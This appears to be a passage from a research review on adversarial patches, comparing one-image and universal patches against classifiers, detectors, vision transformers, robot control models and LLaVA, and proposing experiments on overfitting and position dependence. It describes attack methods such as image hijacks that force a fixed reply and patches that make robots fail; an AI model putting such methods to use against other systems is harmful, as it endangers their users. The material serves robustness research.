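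Even perturbations that work on most images fail on some. When Zhang and colleagues made five perturbations for VGG16, each one left between 1,282 and 1,438 of 50,000 photographs with their original label, and any two failed on more than 1,000 of the same photographs. The resistant photographs tended to contain strong repeated textures of their own.

### Would one image be enough?

These results don't settle whether a better objective would let a one-image patch transfer. Training on one image can work worse than training on none, so a method that needs no images won't necessarily work with one. With a single fixed photograph, the program can fit its pattern to that photograph's peculiarities, which it can't do when it is given only the perturbation and has no background to exploit. This happened to the patch for image A in the first explanation's invented model.

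Lu and colleagues report results for the robot patch with six frames only, so there is no comparison with one frame or any other number. The six frames also share the same task, robot, camera angles, simulator and patch position. Most of these stay the same in the benchmark's other tasks, where only the objects, the instructions and parts of the scene change. Lu and colleagues made a separate patch for each benchmark and don't report trying one benchmark's patch on the other. The evidence for transfer therefore covers one robot's view of many tasks, and within that view the patch stopped working when they moved it unchanged to another corner.

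Work on vision-language-action models suggests that this shared content may matter. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examines patches that an attacker trains on one set of robot tasks and uses on others. It compares the encoder's features with and without the patch and finds that the patched features resemble those of a robot, as if a second, "phantom robot" were in the picture. If so, the patch transfers because every frame contains a robot and every model of this kind must locate it. The patch would be unlikely to work on images without robots, such as holiday photographs. Nobody has tested whether the encoder patch of Lu and colleagues works this way.

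Optimising on one frame might work nearly as well as optimising on six. Although the clean frames were not nearly identical in the encoder's output, the keys and values under the patch hardly changed with the scene, so the optimiser had little frame-specific detail to fit. If s is already small compared with g, the difference between six frames and one should be modest. Optimising on a single frame and running the other 39 tasks would test this with a small fraction of the work of the original evaluation.

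Faint perturbations offer some indirect evidence. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) made a separate perturbation for each of 1,000 images, added it to all the others, and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. Perturbations from a basic sign-step method succeeded on fewer images than perturbations from a method that also resized and padded the image at random, smoothed the gradient and used momentum. This was true of every perturbation they compared.

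Wei and colleagues then developed a method that uses a single image. At each step, their program cuts out a random tenth of the picture, enlarges it to full size, adds the same perturbation to the crop and the whole picture, and pushes both towards the target class. A second term in the objective favours perturbations that give the two similar internal features. Averaged over four source networks, success on other networks rose from 9.8% to 10.9% with the crops and to 15.6% with the second term added, so the second term helped more than the crops. But these figures measure transfer across models, and Wei and colleagues don't report how many other images the full method works on. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposes that strong enough transformations of one image can replace images of many classes, but it also studies transfer across models. The idea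 may not carry over to patches, since *AdvScene* got poor results when it varied a single view of a book.

How long the optimiser runs may matter as much as which images it trains on. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) point out in *On Success and Simplicity* that the usual objective, the log-probability of the target class, has a gradient on the target's logit proportional to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. At 90%, the gradient has already fallen to a tenth of its full strength. If the objective is the target's logit itself, the gradient stays constant. Perturbations that Zhao and colleagues made from one image became much better at fooling other networks when they used this objective and ran far more than the customary 20 or fewer steps. They also used it to make targeted universal perturbations without any training images. Karmon and colleagues already used logits, but they stopped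 at 90%, which ruled out the kind of growth that the robot patch had after its first 25 steps.

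## Does a settled or recognisable pattern show that a patch has overfitted?

Whether a patch has overfitted its training images when its pixels stop changing, or when it resembles an object, depends on which of the three explanations applies. If the first does, a settled one-image patch is a record of one photograph's gradients, so its pattern is specific to that photograph. If the second does, the pattern is one of many that would have fitted the same data equally well. If the third does, the network may respond to the pattern in any picture, in which case settling early would be a good sign for transfer.

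### Universal patches settle too

Metzen and colleagues attacked traffic-light detectors with universal patches of 64 × 64 pixels, which covered 0.45% of each street picture. Each run used new pictures and positions at each of its 4,000 steps, so the patch had no single image to fit. The patches still settled fairly quickly, and the team concluded that longer runs would not have made them stronger. On an ordinary detector, the strongest patch cut the average detection score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, from 0.41 to 0.09.

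The training schedule accounts for some of the settling. The step size shrank a hundredfold over the run, so a run that began by moving each pixel value by 0.1 per step ended by moving it by 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest difference that an image file can store. By then the pixels would look settled even if the gradient still pointed towards a change. Checking whether the attack is still getting stronger is therefore safer than checking whether the pixels are still moving.

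Metzen and colleagues also attacked a detector that they had trained to withstand patches. They started one run from random pixels, another from a piece of a street picture, and a third from such a piece with a filter that removed fine detail. All three patches turned red and cyan, and the two unfiltered ones looked very similar. Metzen and colleagues took this as a sign that the pattern is a minimum of the loss, the quantity that the optimiser lowers, with a "large basin of attraction", meaning that the optimiser reaches the same minimum from many starting points.

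The red-cyan pattern was stable and recurring, but it hardly fooled the detector. Even the strongest attack lowered the score only from 0.41 to 0.38. Such a patch can't have overfitted, because overfitting requires success on the training images. Three runs compared by eye are weak evidence of how common such patterns are, but one case is enough to show that a patch can settle into a pattern without overfitting.

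A settled pattern may also be weaker than one reached from a different starting point. One classifier in the study, which had learned to resist a single, slowly changing patch, classified 49% of clean pictures correctly. The strongest patch that began as random pixels reduced its accuracy to 41%, while the strongest that began as a shrunken photograph reduced it to 9%. When a run settles, the optimiser has found no improvement nearby, but much stronger patches may exist elsewhere.

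If a patch was trained on one image, whether it has settled gives some information about overfitting. To save time while training a network, Metzen and colleagues fitted each patch to one image at one position for no more than ten steps. They acknowledged that the patch would overfit to both, but expected the effect to be weak with so few steps. They did not measure it. If they are right, a one-image patch that has run until its pixels settled, often at the limits of their range, has had far more opportunity to overfit than one that stopped early. But the reason to suspect overfitting is that we know the patch had only one training image.

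### Do new runs reach the same pattern?

Park and colleagues made several universal perturbations for the class "feline", each from a different starting point, and these also looked alike. This conflicts with an earlier result from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who took the low inner products between their five perturbations as evidence of diversity. Park and colleagues doubt that an inner product over pixels measures the right kind of similarity.

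If a pattern of vertical stripes, each two pixels wide and alternating between +1 and −1, is shifted one pixel sideways, half of its pixels agree with the original and half disagree. The normalised inner product of the two versions is therefore exactly 0, the value for unrelated patterns. But a person would call them the same pattern, and a network that slides the same filters across the whole picture would probably respond similarly to both.

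Park and colleagues then tried to produce more varied patterns by penalising perturbations that had similar effects on the network's internal layers, but the same motifs reappeared in different places. They got distinct patterns only by changing the target. With a network trained to separate 60 finer classes, perturbations aimed at six kinds of bird showed, for example, the outline of a chicken or the neck of an ostrich. In these experiments, the network and the target affected the pattern much more than the starting pixels did.

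In a larger comparison, *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, Bayer and colleagues (2025) analysed 375 patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv7. They were testing the manifold hypothesis, which for patches means that effective patterns lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than a patch has pixel values. If the hypothesis holds, a short list of numbers should be enough to describe each patch.

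They compressed every patch with five methods, rebuilt it from the compressed version and tested the result on photographs of people. The best method was principal component analysis, which describes each patch as a weighted sum of the patterns that account for most of the variation among patches. They kept 64 such patterns. The detector scored 0.96 without patches, 0.84 with plain grey patches, 0.70 with the rebuilt patches and 0.57 with the originals. Relative to the grey patches, the rebuilt ones therefore kept about half of the original effect. The patches evidently share a good deal of structure, but the rest of their effect depended on details that the compression lost.

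Patches that looked alike did not reliably have similar effects. On a two-dimensional map that places similar patches near each other, the rebuilt patches closest to their originals were the weakest attacks, with a score of 0.77 (lower is better for the attacker). The method whose patches lay farthest from the originals produced stronger attacks, with a score of 0.72.

Bayer and colleagues made the 375 patches with five combinations of settings for training length, step-size schedule, and how far the program resized and rotated the patch. Patches made with the same settings tended to cluster together, both in their pixels and in their effect on the detector's internal features. Two runs may therefore reach similar patterns because they used the same rotations and sizes, so a test of recurrence should vary these settings as well as the starting pixels. All the patches were trained on one collection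 of 585 photographs and none on a single image, so the study can't show whether one-image patches would lie on the same surface.

### Patches that resemble their target class

The universal patch that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster looks something like a toaster. Metzen and colleagues saw the same effect on a network that sorts small pictures into 200 classes, where their strongest universal patches often resembled the class they produced, such as a police van or an orange. One patch that made the network mistake a chimpanzee for a ladybug began as random pixels, so its resemblance to a ladybug must have come from the network and the optimisation.

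Park and colleagues found that their faint universal perturbations, when magnified, contain what look like dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms, and outlines of cars and trucks. Perturbations made for single images look like noise, and the recognisable shapes became obvious only in perturbations made from about 64 or more images. If anything, a recognisable pattern is evidence against overfitting to one image.

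Park and colleagues found that the parts of a perturbation that most often produced the target class were also the easiest for a person to identify with that class. They cut 64 random squares out of each perturbation, scaled them to equal strength, and tested each square on its own.

But the relabelling test showed that these perturbations carry less information about their target classes than the ones that look like noise. Making them from images of a single class raised the accuracy of a network trained on them only from 23.2% to 23.9%, and using a single breed within a class raised it only to 27.1%.

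Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other models than one-image perturbations did. Park and colleagues made both kinds on one ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only images on which the perturbation had fooled the first network. One-image perturbations produced the target class more often for all ten classes. Each was tested only on the image it was made for, so this result doesn't contradict their failure on new images. A perturbation that looks like its target is therefore likely to transfer across images, but its appearance is not evidence that it will transfer well across models.

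A pattern that looks like a bird to a person may also have little effect on a network. Park and colleagues amplified a universal perturbation for "bird" that resembled a bird, and added it to images. As its strength rose, an ordinary network classified more of the images as birds, but a network trained to resist faint noise did not respond at any strength. A universal perturbation made specifically for the second network did work, but it had to be five times as strong.

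### Why patches against robots look like robot arms

Researchers also disagree about this question for robots. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) trained patches to push a model's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. The objective included nothing about a robot, yet the patches came to look like parts of a robot arm. Four research groups have offered different explanations for this.

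*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues attribute the arm-like patterns to a bias in the model's internal representations, caused by restricted camera views in the training data. If they are right, patches optimised against models trained on more varied views should look less like arms.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, patches aimed at actions either resembled the robot's gripper or had more abstract shapes. The paper instead interprets both as signs that the patches overfitted to the objects, robot and model used in training. It proposes a different objective, which disturbs the model's internal features and produces patches that don't resemble an arm. It predicts that these patches should transfer better to other models.

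Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, suggest that the overfitting is in the model's visual encoder. Robot datasets are small compared with internet datasets, and most of their images come from a fixed camera that always shows the arm. The encoder may therefore have become too sensitive to anything that looks like an arm.

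Fu and colleagues see no overfitting. Their account resembles the "phantom robot" idea from the third explanation. On this account, every such model must locate the robot's arm before it can plan a movement, so an arm-like patch gives it a false position to plan from. If they are right, arm-like patches should transfer to other robot models, and even a plain picture of an arm should do harm.

We can check the prediction in *When Robots Obey the Patch* against the paper's own results. The paper trained patches on OpenVLA, a publicly available robot model, and tested them on that model and three others. Two of the others are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained OpenVLA. One version is a single model for all tasks, and the other uses a separate model for each group of tasks. The third, π0, has a different design and different training data. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that the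 robot completed, with both results where the paper tested two versions of an attack.

| Model tested | Pictures used to train the patch | No patch | Gripper-like patches | Abstract patches | Feature-based patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulated | 76.5% | 0.2%, 0.0% | 6.9% (average) | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA | Real | 76.5% | 3.2%, 0.0% | 30.3% (average) | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, single model | Simulated | 98.25% | 41.25%, 41.25% | 69.25%, 51.50% | 5.75% |
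| OpenVLA-OFT, single model | Real | 98.25% | 73.00%, 65.00% | 81.75%, 91.25% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate models | Simulated | 97.00% | 61.00%, 61.25% | 74.50%, 78.25% | 43.50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, separate models | Real | 97.00% | 87.75%, 84.50% | 90.00%, 90.25% | 61.50% |
| π0 | Simulated | 92.00% | 88.50%, 91.50% | 89.25%, 91.00% | 86.00% |
| π0 | Real | 92.00% | 89.00%, 89.00% | 91.25%, 90.25% | 83.50% |

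The gripper-like patches did not overfit to their training pictures. Those trained on pictures of real robots cut OpenVLA's success in simulation to 3.2% and 0%, while a patch of random noise left it at 71.7%. The gripper-like patches transferred poorly to other models, but they still did more harm than the abstract patches on every version of OpenVLA-OFT, so resembling a gripper can't explain the poor transfer. On π0, neither kind had much effect.

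The feature-based patch transferred better to every model except the original one, as the paper predicts, but it differs from the other patches in more than its looks. In the paper's tests, removing the part of the objective that changes the model's features weakened the attack on the separate OpenVLA-OFT models. The robot's success rate rose from 61.50% to 85.75%, about as high as with the gripper-like patches. A simple linear formula could also predict about 65% of the variation in another model's features from those of the attacked model. Targeting features that models share is therefore a better explanation for the transfer than the absence of an arm. The tests on other models also lack a random-patch control, so it is unclear how much of the smaller drops comes from covering part of the picture.

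Xu and colleagues provide such a control. Their patches disturb only the encoder's output and its match with the instruction, so their objective, too, contains no arm or movement. Patches made against OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 still all resembled a robot arm, though those against π0 resembled one least. This fits their account, because π0 learned from wrist-camera images from the start, whereas OpenVLA-OFT received them only in its later retraining and OpenVLA uses only the fixed camera.

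The failure rates fall in the same order. On average, the optimised patches made OpenVLA fail in 100% of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT in about 65% and π0 in about 46%. Random patches made them fail in about 47%, 14% and 19% respectively, so optimisation added about 53, 51 and 27 percentage points. Most of the difference between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT therefore comes from how much covering part of the image disrupts them, although OpenVLA's rate could not rise above 100%. Xu and colleagues note that the three models differ in more than their cameras, so the comparison only weakly supports the idea that the encoder has overfitted.

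The strongest evidence from Fu and colleagues is that an ordinary picture of a robot arm, pasted in without any optimisation, consistently did more harm than several of the earlier optimised attacks. The picture wasn't fitted to anything, so it can't have overfitted. Brown and colleagues got the opposite result with an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did poorly compared with the optimised patch. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, though, because the evidence for the arm picture concerns transfer across models, where the optimised attacks are weakest.

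Fu and colleagues also built patches whose features inside the model resemble those of a robot arm. Their program pulls the patch's features towards those of words such as "robot" and "claw", and towards those of the real arm in the picture. It also weakens the features that the model attends to most, which include the real arm's. Across 12 models, these patches caused failure in 63.68% of tasks on average, 43 to 45 percentage points more than earlier attacks. This is good evidence that arm-like features can transfer between robot models, though part of the gain may come from weakening the real arm's features. It doesn't explain why other groups' patches came to resemble an arm without being designed to.

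The explanations given by Fu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues lead to different predictions about better training data. If the encoder has overfitted, larger and more varied datasets should make the arm-like patterns fade. If the model needs to see its arm to move it, the patterns should persist however much data it learns from. π0's patches resembled an arm less, which fits the first prediction, but π0 still produced arm-like patches, which fits the second. A proper test would be to train the same model several times, varying only the share of pictures with an arm in view.

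### Measurements that would separate the cases

Experimenters can tell whether a patch has overfitted by comparing its success on training and held-out images, provided they also run a random-patch control, but not by looking at the finished patch. Measuring the similarity between patches trained from different starting pixels, and between patches trained on different photographs, would help to explain the result.

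Retraining a one-image patch from different starting pixels would help distinguish the first explanation from the second. If the score is roughly linear in the pixels, each photograph has one best pattern, and every run should approach it. If one photograph leaves thousands of pixel values undetermined, different runs should produce different patterns. Karmon and colleagues started every patch from zero and stopped at 90% probability, so their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. The table gives the most likely interpretation of four possible results, assuming that every run continues until its patch has settled.

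| Patches from different starts | Patches from different photographs | Success on training photograph | Success on held-out photographs | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Different | High | Low | Each photograph has its own best pattern (first explanation) |
| Different | Different | High | Low | One photograph leaves many patterns possible (second explanation) |
| Alike | Alike | High | High | The network responds to the pattern in any picture (third explanation) |
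| Alike | Alike | Low | Low | The optimiser has settled on a weak pattern, as with the red-cyan patches |

Perturbations that Zhang and colleagues made from quilt images and from accordion images produced different wrong labels, yet such perturbations still worked on most other images. Patterns that differ between training images may therefore transfer well, and only testing on held-out images can show whether they do.

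The experiment would need only 50 patches, made from ten photographs and five starting patterns with one target class throughout. Of the possible pairs of patches, 100 share a photograph but have different starting patterns, and 225 share a starting pattern but have different photographs. Pasting each patch at its original position on the nine other photographs takes 450 tests. The comparison should cover the patches' effects as well as their pixels, for example by correlating the logits that the network gives to each patch on a plain background. The effect can become consistent early in training, as it did for Lu and colleagues' robot patch.

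For robot models, the useful thing to vary is whether the training pictures contain an arm. Fu and colleagues already use a program that outlines the arm in each picture, so they could paint it out and train a patch on what remains. If the patch still came to look like an arm, that shape would have to come from the model. If it didn't, the claim in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that the patch takes its shape from the training scenes would be better supported.

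## Is the failure due to the image or to the position?

A patch trained on one image is usually also trained at only one position. Karmon and colleagues found that such patches failed both when shifted by a pixel and when pasted into other images. Neither result shows which restriction caused the failure, because shifting a patch also changes which background pixels it covers and borders. Separating the causes requires patches trained on many images at one position, or on one image at many positions.

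### Any corner, but only one at a time

Lu and colleagues trained their robot patch at one position, and it carried over to tasks it was not trained on. They also copied it unchanged to the other three corners of the camera view. For comparison, they optimised a new patch at each corner and tested a random patch of the same size there. The table gives FastWAM's success rate over the same 40 tasks as before.

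| Patch | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels (control) | 81.45% | 97.55% | 96.20% | 93.80% |
| Optimised at that corner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper-left patch, copied unchanged | 0% | 93.50% | 94.85% | 95.00% |

Patches optimised separately for each corner all stopped the robot completely, so the upper left isn't a unique weak spot. But when the upper-left patch was copied to the other corners, it did at most about four points more harm than a control patch of random pixels, and in the lower right the robot did slightly better with it than with the control. The patch transfers to other scenes but not to other positions in the image.

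The exact distance of the move may matter. The patch is 81 pixels wide and the view is 224, so the copies lie 143 pixels from the original. The encoder's attention layer works on cells 16 pixels wide, and 143 is one pixel short of nine cells. Each copy was therefore in a new part of the picture and also shifted by one pixel relative to the cells. A move of 128 pixels, exactly eight cells, would have kept the patch's alignment with the cells, but Lu and colleagues don't report one.

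A patch trained on far more images gave much the same result against an object detector. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained a 100 × 100 patch on 10,000 photographs to make the detector YOLOv3 miss every object in the picture. They compared each result with the same photograph carrying a plain white patch, so objects that any square would hide did not count. A patch trained only at the centre of the picture removed 95% of detections on held-out photographs when placed there. Moving it by as little as one pixel cut that to about 18%. Training on 10,000 images had made the patch effective on new photographs, but it still lost most of its effect when moved slightly.

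### Why one pixel matters

Many layers of a convolutional network move their filters two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Suppose such a filter computes a pixel's value minus that of the pixel to its right. On the striped row +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, it gives 2, 2, 2. If the stripes move one pixel sideways, it gives −2, −2, −2. Most networks then replace negative values with zero, so the filter's response disappears, although the pattern looks the same to a person.

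Pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by keeping one value from each small group, has a similar effect. Keeping the larger value of each pair turns 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 0. Shifted one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, which pools to 0, 5, 5. This affects photographs less because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. In a patch, the optimiser can give neighbouring pixels unrelated values, and training at one position never penalises the patch for relying on exact alignment.

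Vision transformers have a coarser version of the problem. A typical one cuts the picture into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies each of a tile's 768 colour values by its own weight. If a patch moves one pixel sideways, each of its values is multiplied by the weight previously applied to a neighbouring pixel, and one column of pixels crosses into the next tile.

The position of the tile grid affects a model's results even on ordinary pictures. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran two widely used models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, with the grid at four offsets half a tile apart and averaged the outputs. This improved the results in all eight comparisons, mostly by about one point. The largest gain was in matching points between two pictures, where DINOv2's accuracy rose from 24.43% to 28.18%. Without an attacker, the grid's position therefore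 lowers results by a few points at most.

A change in position strongly affects the gradients an attacker uses. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took pairs of random crops from one picture and compared their gradients in the area the crops shared. When that area was less than 80% of the total area the two crops covered, the cosine similarity fell below 0.1. The gradients were then nearly orthogonal, so a small step that helps the attack on one crop does almost nothing for it on the other. The researchers attribute this to the fixed tile grid of vision transformers. They found that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept a consistent gradient pattern when the crops overlapped heavily.

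### Shifting a one-image patch by whole tiles

If the grid defeats a shifted patch, shifting the patch by exactly one tile should weaken it less than shifting it by one pixel. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) tested this with one-image patches on two vision transformers, DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, and on ResNets of similar size trained in the same way. Each patch filled one 16 × 16 tile, or 0.5% of the picture, and was designed only to cause a wrong answer. The table gives the share of photographs on which it succeeded.

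| Patch | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph and position | 39.4% | 63.3% | 61.5% |
| Shifted 1 pixel | 0.22% | 2.54% | 0.27% |
| Shifted 16 pixels | 0.46% | 29.15% | 8.43% |
| Shifted 32 pixels | 0.56% | 18.19% | 4.26% |
| Pasted into other photographs | 3.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |

On the transformers, a patch kept far more of its effect after a shift of 16 pixels, which is one whole tile, than after a shift of one pixel. The tile grid therefore explains much of the one-pixel failure on them, but not all of it, because even a whole-tile shift removed about half of the patch's effect on DeiT-tiny and most of it on DeiT-small. Gu and colleagues call the shifted patches "highly effective", which fits DeiT-tiny better than DeiT-small. A whole-tile shift also changes which part of the photograph the patch hides and which position code the network adds to the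 tile.

The ResNet patches probably failed because they depend on the particular pixels around them, as in the first explanation. ResNet18 halves the width of the picture five times, so the cells of its final grid are 32 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel shift keeps the patch aligned with the grid of every layer. If strides were the main reason for the failure, the patch should have recovered at that distance, but it caused errors on only 0.56% of photographs. The figure for ResNet50 was 0.48%. Dependence on the surrounding pixels may also explain why the patches of Karmon and colleagues failed, since Inception v3 is a convolutional network too.

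The patches failed nearly as completely in other photographs as they did when shifted. So for one-image patches this small, changing either the image or the position is enough to cause failure. We shouldn't read much into the small differences between the rows, because the study has no random-patch control for these tests. The need for a control is clearer with patches 112 pixels wide, which hide a quarter of the picture. They made ResNet18 err on 8% to 12% of photographs after every shift, from 4 to 64 pixels, and on 10.6% of other photographs, but hiding a quarter of the picture might cause as many errors by itself.

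As with the robot patch, re-optimising the patch at its new position restores much of the effect. When Gu and colleagues optimised each patch at a random position, usually straddling several tiles, DeiT-small still misclassified 47.9% of photographs. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares patches that fill one tile with patches centred where four tiles meet. On an ordinarily trained DeiT, the patches that filled a tile raised the network's error much more, but both kinds reduced its accuracy to 0%.

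A cleaner test would be to fit a one-image patch to a network that resists small shifts. This would show how much of the patch's fragility remains when sampling can't cause it. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents one such network, a redesigned transformer that gives the same answer about 99% of the time after shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

### The price of working anywhere

Training a patch at random positions lets it work in more places, but makes it weaker at any one of them. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared three ways of placing their patch during training. The patch trained at the centre achieved 95% at that position, while one trained at random positions achieved 72.1%. A third, trained within a window that started at the centre and grew with each pass through the data, achieved 68.3%. Giving each image in a batch its own position raised the last two figures slightly, to 73.5% and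 69.2%. Repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to 3.75 points, so these small gains could be due to chance, and the gap between random and window placement is only slightly larger than that variation.

That gap grew when Pavlitskaya and colleagues also varied the patches' colour, size and angle in training to prepare them for printing. The randomly placed patches then achieved 56.1%, and those trained in a window 35.8%.

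Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, found a milder penalty on a ResNet50. They trained patches under three placement rules: at random, where the network's output was most sensitive to the pixels, or where it was least sensitive. They then tested the patches under each rule. Patches generally worked best under the rule they had trained with, but the randomly placed ones lost little. But all three rules choose a different spot in each photograph, so no patch was trained at only one position. Their results for rotation look more like those of Pavlitskaya and colleagues. Patches trained on a wider range of angles were less effective at their best angle but more effective on average.

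On vision transformers, a movable patch also has to be larger. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small network to produce patches for random positions in many images. On ViT-B/16, a transformer with 16-pixel tiles, patches 80 pixels wide produced the target class in 97.1% of attempts, 64-pixel patches in 69.6%, and 48-pixel patches in only 6.7%. The tile grid may explain this steep drop. A 48-pixel patch fills nine tiles when it lines up with the grid, but usually only four when it doesn't, because its edges fall in tiles that also contain parts of the photograph. An 80-pixel patch always fills at least 16.

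Even a universal patch trained with random shifts works better in some places than in others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* reports that a 50-pixel patch aimed at the class "plate" changed ResNet-50's answer on 39% of photographs when placed at random. It succeeded on 32% at the best of four preset positions around the centre, and on 46% when a separate network, trained to outline objects, chose the spot where the patch covered the most of an object. On three other ordinarily trained networks, this method beat random placement by 6 or 7 percentage points. These differences are modest compared with the sharp drop in success when a patch trained at a single position is moved.

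The same study's most striking figures need more caution. It found at least one position where the plate patch changed the answer for 84% of photographs, and at least one for 94% with a patch aimed at "electric guitar". Shrunk to 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the picture, the plate patch still succeeded on 69%. But the search tried thousands of positions on each photograph and counted any wrong answer as a success, and the study has no random patch for comparison. The map may also be less complete than its description, since the design calls for about 19 billion placements and the published version holds about 100 million predictions.

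### One image, many positions

Most work on movable patches varies both the images and the positions, as Brown and colleagues did in 2017 and *When Robots Obey the Patch* does for robots. Training on one image at many positions is much rarer.

The closest experiment is in *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023), which tried to make LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, reply with one fixed sentence whatever the user asked. Training varied the users' requests but not the photographs. At a fixed position, a patch 60 pixels wide, covering 7% of the picture, succeeded on 95% of new requests. When the position changed at random in both training and testing, a patch 160 pixels wide, covering 51% of the picture, succeeded on 98%, and one 120 pixels wide never succeeded.

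A patch can therefore learn to work at many positions without many photographs, but here it needed seven times the area. The result gives little evidence about other photographs, because Bailey and colleagues tested the patches only on new requests. A 160-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture also always hides the middle, and can move only 64 pixels horizontally or vertically. Varying the position does seem to have some of the effect of varying the image, because the moving patches developed recognisable text and objects, as the universal perturbations of Park and colleagues did once they had enough training images.

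*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) also varies the patch's position on a single image, but only to find the best position, so each finished patch is still optimized for one place.

The table sets out what these experiments show for each combination.

| Training images | One position in training | Random positions in training |
|---|---|---|
| One | Karmon and colleagues: fails after a one-pixel shift and on other photographs. Gu and colleagues: the same, but partly survives whole-tile shifts on transformers | Bailey and colleagues: works at random positions if it covers half the picture; other photographs untested |
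| Many | Pavlitskaya and colleagues: 95% on new photographs at the trained position, about 18% one pixel away. Lu and colleagues: works on new tasks, fails in other corners | Karmon and colleagues: works at most positions on new photographs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues: 72.1%. Shao: 97.1% at 80 pixels, 6.7% at 48 |

A patch trained across the whole frame of one image could plausibly either work or fail on other images. Each move puts the patch against a different background, much as a new image would. A 42-pixel patch has 66,564 possible positions in a 299-pixel image, but at most 49 patches of that size fit without overlapping. One image might then supply a few dozen fairly distinct backgrounds, more than the 12 screenshots that were enough for Aichberger and colleagues.

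On the other hand, the main object and original class are the same at every position in a photograph, so the patch only has to overcome that one class. The gradients at different positions probably have a good deal in common, and averaging them can't remove the shared part. The faint perturbations that Park and colleagues made from altered copies of one image fell between the two outcomes.

### A test that would settle it

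The experiment needs four groups of patches, one for each combination in the table, all with the same size, objective, pixel range and number of steps. Ten photographs would give ten patches for each one-image group, and ten sets of 100 photographs would give ten for each of the other two groups. Training all 40 on both a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-small would show whether the tile grid changes the answer. Training should continue until the score on the training images stops rising, rather than stopping at 90% probability.

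Two positions a pixel apart share nearly all their background, so holding out scattered positions would hardly test whether a patch works at new ones. It would be better to divide the frame into 16 squares and keep the patch's centre out of four of them during training. Each finished patch would then be tested at held-out positions on its training photographs, at training positions on held-out photographs, and at held-out positions on held-out photographs. With 100 held-out photographs and 20 positions, the last test takes 2,000 pictures per patch, or 160,000 for all 80 patches. A random patch should go through the same tests, and the results should be reported as the optimised patch's gain over it.

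The one-image patches trained at random positions will be the most informative. If they work at new positions in their own photograph but fail on other photographs, image and position are separate causes, and variety in one doesn't make up for a lack of it in the other. If they do nearly as well on other photographs as patches trained on 100, the single position was the main reason the patches of Karmon and colleagues failed. If they fail even on their own training photograph, as the 120-pixel patches on LLaVA did with new requests, the experimenters should repeat the test with larger patches before drawing any conclusion.

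For patches trained at one position, one more measurement would help show whether a patch fails after a shift because of the network's sampling or because of its new surroundings. Experimenters would shift the patch alone by 1, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, then shift the patch and photograph together by the same amounts, using photographs slightly larger than the network's input so that no blank edge appears. Shifting them together keeps the patch's surroundings the same and changes only where the network's strides or tiles fall. A patch that still works after the joint shift but fails when moved alone depends on the pixels next to it.

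## Does protection against one-image patches also protect against universal ones?

A robustness test has to imitate some attacker, and one-image patches and universal patches suit different ones.

Some attackers know the exact image the model will receive. Someone who uploads a photograph to an identity check, or edits a screenshot before sending it to a chatbot, controls every pixel of the file. A patch fitted to that file at one position is enough, even if it would fail on any other picture.

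Other attackers have to make the patch before the picture exists. A sticker on a road sign, for example, must work in frames that a passing car has not yet taken. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* assumes an attacker like this, who optimises a patch on a public robot model and then uses it against robots whose owners have retrained that model for other tasks. Aichberger and colleagues hid an attack in a social media post, which is a similar case because the attacker can't know what else will be on the reader's screen.

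### Why training on one-image patches might be enough

Developers would rather train a model against one kind of patch than two, and there is a simple argument for choosing one-image patches. Let L(x, p) be 1 if patch p makes the model err on image x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average over x of [ max over p of L(x, p) ] ≥ max over p of [ average over x of L(x, p) ]

The left side is the success rate of an attacker who picks the best patch for each image separately. The right side is the success rate of the best single patch. Suppose one patch fools the model on the first two of three images, and another fools it only on the third. An attacker who picks a patch for each image succeeds on all three, but one who must use the same patch everywhere succeeds on two. The left side can never be smaller, because an attacker who picks a patch for each image can always pick the universal one. A model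 that no one-image patch can fool is therefore also safe from universal patches of the same size at the same positions.

However, the inequality compares the best possible patches, while a program finds only the best patch it can reach in a limited number of steps.

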